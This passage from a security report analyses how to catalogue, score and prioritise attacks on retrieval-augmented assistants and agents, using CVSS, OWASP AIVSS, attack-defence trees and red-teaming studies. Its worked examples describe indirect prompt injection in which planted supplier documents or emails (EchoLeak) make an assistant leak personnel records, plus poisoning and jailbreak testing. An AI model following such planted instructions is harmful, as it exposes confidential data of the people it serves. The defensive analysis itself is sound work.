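| Indirect prompt injection | Generation | CWE-1427 | Integrity of the answer | 7 |
| Data theft | Retrieval | CWE-200 | Confidentiality of the documents | 15 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether the store contains a certain record) | Retrieval | CWE-200 | Confidentiality of that fact | 4 |

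The owner describes a deployment by six properties: the type of RAG system, who can add documents, how exposed it is to networks, whether it remembers conversations, where the language model runs, and whether the system can take actions. Fixed rules then remove a risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the staff assistant handles only text, remembers conversations, runs on the company network and uses a model in the cloud. The filter removes five of the 41 risks, leaving 36. One of the five requires a knowledge graph, and the other four require images or other media. The filter also marks three confidentiality risks as increased because an outside provider processes the data. If the company stopped accepting supplier proposals and indexed only internal documents, the filter would also mark four risks as reduced, including document poisoning.

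The filter is more useful for sorting risks than for shortening the list. In the paper's example, an online shop with image search, it removes only one of the 41 risks and increases three others.

It would also miss much of what makes path A dangerous. Nouyep and colleagues model each attack separately, so hidden instructions and data theft appear as two unlinked entries. The rule for systems that take actions adds an entry point, but the catalogue has no attacks that start there, so giving the assistant an email tool would add no risks to its profile.

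The rule about internal documents could make path C seem safer than it is, because a disgruntled employee is an internal source. The CWE labels are of limited help with such attacks. Of the 16 attacks that enter through document intake, 14 are poisoning attacks, and CWE-345 alone isn't enough to determine how their fixes should differ.

The catalogue also lists five risks for which the team found no documented defence, three of which concern the answer the system returns. Only nine of the 43 publications focus on defence, so the gaps may partly reflect what researchers choose to study. One person extracted the entries, and the team did not measure whether someone else would have made the same choices.

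### Labels from a red-teaming agent

Labeling the findings by hand takes a long time when a test produces hundreds of them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that adds the labels itself. The tester states a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses among more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways to transform a prompt, writes and runs the test program, and scores the responses. The platform then labels each finding using OWASP, ATLAS and other frameworks.

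Those labels come from the goal's category and the type of attack, so they describe the test the agent ran and may not identify the flaw that let the attack succeed. For example, if the agent tested path A with an injection, it might label the result only as prompt injection.

The team tested the agent on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a chat model that had no documents or tools in this test. In about three hours, the agent made 674 attacks toward 68 goals. The published mapping for this test has only one OWASP label, Prompt Injection, which gives a developer little help in telling apart findings that ranged from ransomware code to a job advertisement with gendered language.

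The paper reports a success rate of 85%, which matches its 573 findings from 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks succeeded fully and another 20 partly, for a combined rate of 62%. The remaining 152 findings therefore appear to be refusals, and the platform rated the same number of findings as low severity. If they are refusals, about a quarter of the findings with security labels record attacks that the model refused.

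Dheekonda and colleagues don't measure how often the labels are correct. One ATLAS label in their general mapping looks wrong. They use AML.T0049 for supply-chain compromise, but ATLAS uses it for exploiting a public-facing application. People can review each finding and change its outcome or severity, but a reviewer who checks only those fields could miss a wrong taxonomy label.

The advisory study gives some idea of how well people agree on such labels. Before the two annotators discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their score on another agreement measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.95. AC1 can be much higher than kappa when most labels are absent from most cases, as they were here.

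These figures show that careful people mostly agree on labels, but they don't measure how accurate an agent would be. A company could measure that by having two people label a sample of its findings without seeing the agent's choices, then comparing the results. Shifat and colleagues have released their labelled advisories and plan to use them to develop automatic methods.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance labels is easy to mistake for security. Someone still has to decide which findings matter in a particular deployment and which come from scoring errors.

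### Tests generated from a taxonomy

A taxonomy can also guide the choice of tests before there are any findings. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) bases its tests of coding agents on risk categories from OWASP, CWE, NIST (the US standards agency) and MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues attacks on conventional computer systems.

In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) generate tests from their own taxonomy of seven categories: governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, agent behaviour and access control. Their program needs only a short description of the system being tested. It starts with a sample request for each category, then alters and combines requests into conversations. It rejects conversations that are too similar to one another and produces 120 scenarios per category. A privacy scenario might begin with a request for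 help finding a contact and end with a request for every customer's email address.

A language model judges each response against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the share the agent violated. People review responses that score above 0.6, and a confirmed finding has its score raised by 10%. An agent that violates four of five criteria scores 0.8, or 0.88 after confirmation. One that violates all five can score 1.1, so the category averages are not true percentages.

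Kumar and colleagues tested a restaurant receptionist built as a single agent and a stock adviser built from several agents, each with four different language models. The average governance risk was 56.25%, privacy risk reached 65% in the multi-agent system, and the highest score for agent behaviour was 85%. They conclude that a system's architecture matters more than its model. But the two systems also do different jobs with different tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the task.

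The scores also don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. The team first ran the scenarios on a baseline agent and replaced any that provoked no worrying response, so the final set favours attacks that had already shown some effect. Each category has its own criteria, so a higher score for agent behaviour than for privacy doesn't mean agent behaviour is the more urgent problem.

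The access-control category would be useful for the staff assistant because it includes confused deputies, so the program should generate requests like the one in path B. Path A would be harder to cover, because the scenarios are conversations with the agent and path A starts with a document.

Respan recommends marking any category that a test didn't reach as untested rather than passed. It notes that tests for Supply Chain and for Data and Model Poisoning require access to how a system is built and how it takes in data. A company that tested its assistant only through the chat window should therefore mark Data and Model Poisoning as untested, even though paths A and C both begin in that category.

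## How is the severity of a single vulnerability scored?

A taxonomy label identifies the kind of flaw a tester has found, but not how serious it is. For ordinary software, the standard measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns and maintains it. Scores below 4.0 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical.

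Most people quote the base score. It rates the flaw itself, based on a reasonable worst case and an attacker who already knows about the flaw. It does not account for financial loss or the number of customers affected.

### The base score in version 3.1

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. An analyst picks a value for each, and most values stand for a fixed number.

| Metric | What it describes | Values |
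|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to act | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
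| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | The damage of each kind | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

(If the scope changes, low and high privileges count as 0.68 and 0.5.)

The first four metrics give the exploitability score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction.

The last three give the impact. With *C*, *I* and *A* for the three kinds of damage,

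*S* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*),

Impact = 6.42 × *S* if the scope is unchanged, or

Impact = 7.52 × (*S* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*S* − 0.02)¹⁵ if it changes.

The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

The formula's constants come from expert judgement. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores matched those levels. The group accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended level.

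In the injection step of path A, the staff assistant's model follows hidden instructions in a supplier's proposal. The supplier submits it through a web form, so the vector is network and the attacker needs no privileges. An employee has to ask about suppliers, so user interaction is required. If the instructions work reliably once the model reads them, the complexity is low, and

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84,

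or about 2.8 out of a possible 3.9. Another analyst could argue that the attacker can't control what the retriever returns and set the complexity to high. The score would then be 1.6.

Path B also gets 2.8. The employee who asks for a colleague's file needs an ordinary account (0.62) but no help from anyone else (0.85), so the formula multiplies the same numbers in a different order. If both flaws expose a confidential record without a change of scope or any other damage, both have a base score of 6.5, even though path B takes only one plain question and path A needs a planted document, a matching question and a model that follows the document's instructions.

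### Scoring EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the attack described earlier in which an outsider's email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Some of the metrics are easy to set. The attacker worked over the network without an account, and the loss of confidentiality was high. Suppose the complexity is low, because the attack worked once the researchers had found a way past the filters. Three metrics remain debatable, and the equations give these scores for different choices:

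| Scope | Integrity impact | User interaction | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | None | 7.5 (high) |
| Unchanged | Low | None | 8.2 (high) |
| Changed | None | None | 8.6 (high) |
| Changed | Low | None | 9.3 (critical) |
| Unchanged | None | Required | 6.5 (medium) |
| Changed | Low | Required | 8.2 (high) |

Scope depends on where the analyst draws the boundary around Copilot. Under FIRST's rules, a database that serves only one application counts as part of that application. A mailbox also serves the employee and other programs, which favours scoring the scope as changed. But the analyst could treat Copilot and the mailbox as parts of one Microsoft service under one set of access rules, and leave the scope unchanged.

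The integrity score depends on whether altering Copilot's answer counts as tampering. It could justify a low impact, but the attack as described changed no stored file. For user interaction, the recipient didn't click anything, though an assistant normally retrieves emails because somebody has asked it a question.

A vendor and a public vulnerability database could therefore agree on every fact about EchoLeak and still publish scores of 9.3 and 7.5. Changing only the scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap, and changing only the integrity impact accounts for 0.7. A company that fixes critical flaws first would treat the two scores differently, so it should read the metric values as well as the overall score.

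### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) deals with some of these disputes by dropping the scope metric and scoring damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. For EchoLeak, an analyst could record the effect on Copilot separately from the loss of mailbox data, but would still have to decide where the boundary between the two systems lies.

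User interaction now has three values. "Passive" applies when a person triggers an attack through ordinary use, such as opening a web page that someone has tampered with, so it also fits the employee who asks about suppliers. "Active" applies when a person takes a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a security warning.

Version 4.0 also splits the old complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only defences the attacker must get around, such as a built-in injection filter. A new metric, attack requirements, covers the other conditions an attack depends on, which arguably include the retriever's choice of passages.

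The new metric records only whether such conditions exist. An injection that works 90% of the time could get the same values as one that works 1% of the time, if both depend on retrieval. Success rates in the public competition described earlier differed widely between models, but CVSS has no metric for success rate.

The new version also calculates scores differently. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 sets of similar severity, and experts ranked the sets by comparing examples from them. A lookup table gives each set a score, with small adjustments for differences within the set. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) now supports the new version.

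A base score is meant only as a starting point. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes it as worst-case severity that ignores the particular system, and strongly recommends adding threat and environmental metrics. The threat metric records whether anyone has published or used an exploit. The owner can use the environmental metrics to enter local defences, the importance of the data and the possibility of injury. If the owner leaves them blank, version 4.0 assumes the worst case. No vendor will publish a base score for a private assistant, so its owner has to supply the base, threat and environmental values.

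Ghosh and colleagues consider CVSS perfectly suitable for security flaws in an AI product. They object, however, that a flaw in one component, such as untrusted data in a tool's output, can harm a user downstream. The separate impact metrics in version 4.0 partly address this by letting an analyst record that harm. But the analyst still has to know that the harm is possible, which usually requires tracing the path.

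### Do the scores tell attacks apart?

A score is useful for ranking only if different attacks get different scores. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested this on 56 attacks against language models, eight of each of seven kinds: jailbreaks with access to the model's internals, jailbreaks without it, prompt injection, evasion, membership inference, copying a model, and poisoning or backdoors.

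Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) scored every attack using CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC, which sorts vulnerabilities with decision trees. The researchers averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result and checked the models' reasoning.

They then measured how much each factor varied. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories such as those in CVSS they used entropy,

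*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of attacks with each value. If all 56 attacks have the same value, the entropy is 0 and the factor can't help rank them. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two values gives 1, and a split of 54 to 2 gives only 0.22.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that scores varied little across attacks. Factors with fixed values or a narrow technical meaning, including those in CVSS, were the least suitable, while more general factors separated the attacks better. They concluded that language models need their own scoring systems.

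The method could have produced some of this uniformity, because averaging three answers removes disagreement and tends to pull scores towards the middle. Low variation is a fault only if the attacks really differ in severity, and the researchers had no independent measure of harm to compare with the scores. Many of the attacks also weren't set in a particular application, so there was no sensitive data, such as a personnel file, for them to expose.

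To test how well the models rate vulnerabilities, Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the models' ratings of nine ordinary software flaws with existing ones. The CVSS values matched completely for seven of the nine flaws, but the SSVC values matched for only one. In one of the two CVSS mismatches, the official rating was that an attacker needs high privileges and the models' rating was that an attacker needs none, which raises the base score from 7.2 to 9.8. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original ratings, but FIRST defines base metrics as constant over time. The nine flaws were also public, so their official ratings may have been in the models' training data.

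Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept the finding for attacks scored in isolation, but argue that CVSS can separate them better once an analyst combines the steps into paths. They model a healthcare assistant with attack-defence trees. Each tree has a harmful goal at its root, such as leaking patient records, and the steps an attacker needs below it. They score the steps' exploitability from comparable published vulnerabilities where these exist and from stated assumptions where they don't, and take the impact from the goal.

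This would help with paths A and B. Their two flaws have the same exploitability score, but path A also needs the planted proposal and a way to send the record out. A combined score could account for these extra steps, using methods the next section covers. Assigning impact to the goal also avoids having to decide how much damage an injection does on its own, since the damage depends on the tools the model can reach.

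This reply doesn't remove the original weakness, however. If most steps get similar scores, the path scores will differ mainly because of the number of steps and how they connect. The path scores will be further apart, but an owner would still need evidence that higher-scoring paths are more dangerous.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead keeps CVSS and adds points for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on it. Its example is a database flaw in a passive reporting tool, which becomes far worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

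The formula is

AIVSS = [ *B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T* ] × *M*.

*B* is the CVSS 4.0 base score, and OWASP tells analysts not to substitute a version 3.1 score. *F* is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. *M* is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. The agent's abilities raise the score part of the way from the base score to 10.

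One of OWASP's worked examples resembles path C. A disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the document store of a company's public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS base score is 5.8, and the ten factors have these values:

| Factor | What it describes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 1 |
| Tools | Range and power of its tools | 0.5 |
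| Language | Control through ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Use of wider surroundings to decide | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different results from the same input | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing its decisions | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Changing roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own code, tools or settings | 1 |

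The factors add up to 7.5. With a working demonstration and no defences,

AIVSS = 5.8 + (4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97) = 8.86,

which OWASP rounds to 8.9. The flaw moves from medium to the top of the high band.

The last factor's score of 1 is questionable. OWASP's scale reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. The example gives a 1 because retrieval changes what the agent knows, which would be true of almost any RAG system. Scoring this factor 0 would lower the total to 8.4.

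Adding the factors also narrows the differences between flaws. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread over all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. OWASP advises analysts to treat scores within a band as equal, so an owner with these ten findings would have seven tied for first priority. OWASP also warns that the method can reorder findings substantially, but in its examples only one pair changes places, and both findings in that pair are rated critical under AIVSS.

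The problem would be worse within a single system, because many of the factors describe the agent and would be the same for every flaw in it. For an agent like the one above, with a factor sum of 7.5 and no defences, a one-point difference in CVSS shrinks to 0.27 points, and even a trivial flaw with a base score of 0.1 gets 7.3, which is high. With strong defences, no flaw can score above 6.7, which is medium.

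The uplift can still help an owner choose a type of repair. When most of a score comes from the agent's factors, OWASP recommends limiting the agent, for example by restricting its tools or shortening its memory, before working on the underlying flaw.

### Where the AIVSS weights came from

The ten factors count equally, so a long memory adds as much to the score as powerful tools do. OWASP set the lower limit for defences at 0.67 by agreement among the designers. It calls the figure provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

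OWASP's evidence so far is a December 2025 survey in which the project's contributors ranked ten kinds of risk to agents. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. The survey therefore gives the formula little support, though the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because the example describes a mild case in which an assistant without tools gives inaccurate answers. OWASP itself calls the survey one data point, and contributors' opinions can't establish whether attackers exploit high-scoring flaws more often or do more damage with them.

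## How are whole paths scored, and which fix should come first?

CVSS and AIVSS each rate one flaw, but most attackers have to get through several steps before they do any harm. Nagaraja and Bahsi combine the ratings of the steps into a score for the whole path, then compare how much different defences lower it. They apply this method to a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. They work from its design instead of a running system, because the method is meant for early development. The assistant's orchestrator plans the work, passes requests to a language model and calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

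The attacker has one of three goals: to interfere with medical procedures, leak health records, or block access to those records. Each goal has its own attack-defence tree.

### How the trees work

The attacker's steps are placed below the goal, and defences are attached to the steps they hinder. Steps combine in three ways, each with its own rule for scoring exploitability. A higher score means an easier attack.

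| Connector | What the attacker needs | Example | Combined exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Any one of the steps | Hijack a user's account, or intercept the user's traffic | The highest score among the steps |
| AND | All the steps, in any order | A model trained on patient records, and access to that model | The lowest score among the steps |
| SAND (sequential AND) | All the steps, in a set order | Gain control of the prompt, then inject instructions | The lowest score among the steps |

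The rules in the table assume that an attacker with a choice takes the easiest option, while an attacker who needs every step is limited by the hardest one. Under these rules, adding an easy step to a path does not change its score. ATAG instead multiplies success rates, so every uncertain step lowers the path's score.

Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each path into preconditions, execution and impact. For path A through the staff assistant, the precondition is a supplier's proposal in the index, the execution is the model following the hidden instructions, and the impact is the loss of a personnel record. Only preconditions and execution have exploitability scores. The impact belongs to the goal at the root, and they add it once, at the end.

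This avoids counting the same damage at several steps and lets one step appear in several trees. For example, an attacker who hijacks a doctor's session could use it to change medical advice or to read records. The hijacking is equally difficult in both cases, but the damage differs.

### From single flaws to a path score

To score a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published vulnerability that involves a similar technique and use its CVSS 3.1 exploitability metrics. If several vulnerabilities fit, they take the highest score. If none fits, they adapt the metrics of the closest match and record their reasons.

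They make one adjustment for the link between preconditions and execution. If most of the possible preconditions have low attack complexity, they set the complexity of the execution step to low. Otherwise, including when there is a tie, they set it to high. Writing *P* for the preconditions and *V*\* for the adjusted execution step, the path's exploitability is

*E*(path) = min( *E*(*P*), *E*(*V*\*) ).

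The method then adds the goal's impact in the usual CVSS way, with the scope unchanged.

Their most complete calculation is for prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures. The attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model and can do so in five ways, all over a network.

| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges needed | Action by a user | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
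| Hijack a user's account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Hijack a user's computer | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Be a malicious user | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Steal a session key or API key | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Intercept a web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |

Any one of these is enough, so *E*(*P*) is the highest score, 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step also gets low complexity. The borrowed metrics for both direct and indirect injection require no privileges and no action by a user, which gives

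*E*(*V*\*) = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The path's exploitability is therefore also 3.89. For this goal, the loss of integrity is high and the other two kinds of damage are zero, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum is 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, a high severity.

### Dominant paths and choke points

The three trees have 15 main branches between them, with these scores before any defences:

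| Attacker's goal | Branches that score 7.5 | Branches that score less |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures | Prompt injection, poor session management, orchestration errors, model tampering | Interception of a web session, 5.9 |
| Leak health records | Compromise of a user's session, compromise of the model's session, extraction of data the model has memorised | None |
| Stop access to records | Abuse of the orchestrator, exhaustion of resources, failure of outside services, prompt injection, model tampering, abuse of access controls | Flooding the model with prompts, 6.5 |

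Thirteen of the 15 branches have the same score, so at this stage combining steps into paths barely helps to distinguish attacks by CVSS score, although Nagaraja and Bahsi had argued that it would. They attribute the ties to their choice of attacks, most of which an outsider can carry out over a network without an account, and to using one high impact value for each goal. Most of the paths are at the top of the scale, as 3.89 is the highest exploitability that CVSS 3.1 allows.

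The equal impact values are a more serious problem for ranking. Wrong medical treatment, leaked records and an unavailable service all add 3.60 to the score, so the method can't put wrong treatment, which might kill a patient, ahead of the others. One of the two lower scores is also uncertain, because the vulnerability used for prompt flooding had no official CVSS 3.1 score and the researchers derived one themselves.

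Nagaraja and Bahsi caution that two paths with the same score aren't necessarily equally risky. They regard the scores mainly as a way to compare a path before and after a defence is added, and use the tree to find where a defence should go.

Their tables contain two candidates for a choke point, a step shared by several paths where one fix interrupts them all. Weak authentication is a possible precondition in ten of the 15 branches, including all seven that stop access to records, but it is only one of several alternatives. Those seven branches share five preconditions. Weak authentication and unlimited use of input interfaces both score 3.89, so fixing only one leaves the branch scores unchanged because the attacker can still use the other. Fixing both would lower the scores of all seven branches to 6.5 or less.

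Prompt injection is the better choke point, although it appears in only three branches, one for each goal. Under the paper's rules, a guardrail that makes injection more complex would lower the scores of all three from 7.5 to 5.9.

### Preconditions first, guardrails first, or both

To compare defences, Nagaraja and Bahsi represent each one as a change to a CVSS metric. Multi-factor authentication raises the privileges an attacker needs from low to high. Login sessions that expire quickly raise the attack complexity, and requiring human approval means the attack also needs a user to act. They also give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, which reflects engineering work, new infrastructure, operating effort and inconvenience to users.

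For the prompt-injection path, the results were:

| Defences | *E*(*P*) | *E*(*V*\*) | Path exploitability | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the easiest precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
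| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening only one precondition reduces the path's exploitability the least, because the attacker moves to the next easiest one. Hardening all five reduces it by 58%, while guardrails alone reduce it by 43% and require no changes to accounts or devices.

Adding human approval to the hardened preconditions doesn't lower the score any further, because only the hardest step counts. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as useful, since it helps an owner avoid redundant protection, though they still recommend human approval as a last safeguard for important clinical actions. But an attacker would normally fail more often against two difficult steps than against one, and multiplying probabilities would reflect that.

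They also compared defences for orchestration errors, in which an attacker forges tasks or corrupts the memory that the assistant's components share. Controls on execution alone, such as a list of permitted tasks, reduced the exploitability score from 3.89 to 1.62. Hardening all the preconditions achieved the same reduction, but at cost levels of 3–4 rather than 2–4. Execution controls therefore look like the better first fix for orchestration errors, whereas hardening the preconditions gave the lower score for prompt injection.

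The cost levels can mislead when a fix combines several controls, because the range shows the level of each control without adding them up. For prompt injection, hardening the easiest precondition costs "3" because it ties each session to a known device. Hardening all five preconditions costs "2–3", which looks slightly cheaper, although it includes the same device control and five others. Adding the levels wouldn't give the total cost either, because they only put costs in order, and a level-4 control may cost far more than two level-2 controls.

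### How much the borrowed scores leave out

A published CVSS score describes a particular flaw in a particular product. When Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow it for a similar attack step in the healthcare assistant, it indicates how easy the step would be if the assistant had such a flaw, not whether it has one. Borrowed scores are reasonable for a design nobody has built yet, but once the system is running, the owner should replace them with test results.

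Defences are scored more crudely. Attack complexity has only two values, so a guardrail that stops a fifth of injections and one that stops nearly all of them can both change it from low to high, which cuts exploitability by 43%. Adding a second guardrail that raises complexity then lowers the score no further. One of the guardrails, at cost level 1, puts outside text in separate, marked fields. By the paper's rules, it would lower the score as much as the whole set of prompt guardrails. An owner who relied on the score might add only this one, although a model can ignore the markers.

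Some useful defences don't lower the exploitability score. In path A, the injection works only after an employee asks about suppliers, so that step already requires user action, and adding human approval to it would not change its score. Monitoring and logging don't affect exploitability either, because they don't make an individual attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that monitoring and logging reduce the damage, and treat them separately.

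The majority rule for complexity can make a system look safer than it is. The researchers call it conservative to treat a tie as high complexity, but high complexity lowers the risk score. In one of their examples, an attacker has two easy ways in and the defender hardens one. The resulting tie cuts the exploitability of the execution step from 2.84 to 1.62, although the attacker can still use the other way in. If a path has one easy precondition and a tester discovers a second, difficult one, the score can fall from 7.5 to 5.9 even though the attacker now has an extra option. Using the complexity of the easiest precondition would avoid this.

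### Fixing the vulnerabilities that others depend on

Another way to choose the first fix is to find which vulnerabilities make others exploitable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from one vulnerability to another if the first can lead to the second.

If the graph has no loops, the owner should start with the root vulnerabilities, which have no arrows leading into them. Fixing a root also protects any vulnerability that an attacker can exploit only through that root. A vulnerability that an attacker can also exploit directly or through another root still needs its own fix.

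A loop has no obvious starting point, so Maloyan groups vulnerabilities that all lead to one another (a strongly connected component, in graph theory). Replacing each group with a single node produces a graph without loops, and the owner first fixes the groups that no arrow enters from outside.

A self-copying injection could travel round such a loop in the staff assistant. The index accepts text without checking it, the model follows instructions in that text, and the assistant saves its output where the index will read it. If the company checked the assistant's own files before indexing them, it would break the loop, but a new supplier proposal could still start path A.

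Maloyan notes that fixing one vulnerability in a cycle breaks the cycle. In a larger group, though, several cycles may overlap, and some may not pass through the vulnerability the owner fixed.

Evidence from ordinary software modestly supports recording dependencies. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) found a weak but statistically significant tendency for vulnerabilities to occur in connected packages. When both a base package and one that relied on it had recorded vulnerabilities, the base package's was recorded first in 60% of cases. That is not far above half, and the order of recording doesn't show that one flaw led to the other. The study recommends using dependency information to supplement individual scores.

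For paths A, B and C, the rule narrows the choice to two root causes: the unreviewed documents behind A and C, and the missing permission check that contributes to A and B. The owner still has to decide which to fix first, based on both the size of the risk and the cost of the repair.

### Ranking paths A, B and C

Suppose the false document in path C gives a wrong bank account number for a supplier instead of a wrong leave policy. The main flaws in paths A and B each scored 6.5 on their own, and the whole paths keep that score under the healthcare paper's rules. Path C also scores 6.5 because, like path A, it has an easy precondition (3.89) followed by a step that requires an employee to ask a question (2.84).

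Estimates of probability and loss can separate them. The figures in this example are invented.

| Path | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. The assistant gives a false bank account number | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| A. A supplier's proposal makes the assistant email out a personnel record | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| B. An employee obtains a colleague's file | 30% | $80,000 | $24,000 |

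Path C ranks first, so an owner following the ranking would fix it first. The next table instead compares four possible fixes by how much expected loss each would remove in its first year.

| Fix | Removed from A | Removed from B | Removed from C | Total removed | Cost | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the employee's own permissions | $24,000 | $21,600 | $0 | $45,600 | $20,000 | $2.28 |
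| Take bank details only from the finance system | $0 | $0 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 | $1.80 |
| Limit email to approved addresses | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $1.50 |
| Review every supplier proposal | $27,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $1.18 |

The permission check removes 90% of the risk from path B. It also removes 80% of the risk from path A, assuming that most employees who ask about suppliers aren't allowed to open personnel records. Limiting email removes only 40% of path A's risk because the data could leave by another route, such as an image link. Reviewing proposals removes 90% of path A's risk but only half of path C's, since an employee could still plant the false number.

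The permission check is the best first fix, even though it does nothing for the top-ranked path, because it acts at a choke point shared by paths A and B. If it helped only path A, it would remove $1.20 of risk per dollar spent, or $1.08 if it helped only path B, and in either case the finance-system fix for path C would come first.

A fix can affect more than one path and still rank low. Reviewing proposals also affects two paths and removes more risk than any other single fix, but it costs so much that it removes the least risk per dollar.

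After each fix, the owner has to recalculate the benefits of the remaining fixes. With the permission check in place, path A's expected loss falls to $6,000. Limiting email would now remove only $2,400 of expected loss at a cost of $8,000, so it is no longer worth the money on these figures. Taking bank details from the finance system still removes $36,000 and becomes the second fix. Together, the two fixes cost $40,000 and reduce the total expected loss from $94,000 to $12,400. Spending the same $40,000 on reviewing proposals would have left the total expected loss at $47,000.

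The order also depends on the cost estimates. If the permission check cost more than about $25,300, the finance-system fix should come first.

### Shared fixes in ordinary software

Developers face a similar choice when they update software packages, because one upgrade can remove several vulnerabilities. *KEVGraph* (2026) treats the choice as a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find a small set of upgrades that together remove all the vulnerabilities. It also prioritizes vulnerabilities listed as already exploited by attackers.

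In a test on 924 JavaScript projects, the method needed 417 upgrades, 15.9% fewer than a random order and fewer than any order based on severity. It fixed an exploited vulnerability in its first step, while an order based on CVSS reached one 17 steps later. This early success is unsurprising because the method had the list of exploited vulnerabilities from the start, and only five of the 1,046 vulnerabilities were on it. The saving in upgrades is more relevant to choke points, because it comes from choosing fixes that cover several problems. The owner of a private assistant has no comparable list and would have to rely on tests and logs.

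Putting fixes in a good order doesn't help until someone installs them. A November 2026 review by Dehghantanha cites Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The review recommends separating parts of the system to limit what an attacker could gain in the meantime. The company could remove the personnel folder from the staff assistant's index immediately and restore it when the permission check is ready.

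### Reporting, repair and retesting

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 20, 2026) covers this work in the last two of its eight phases, reporting and remediation, which come right after impact assessment. The manual calls for reproducible findings, measurable outcomes, and cooperation with the system's defenders.

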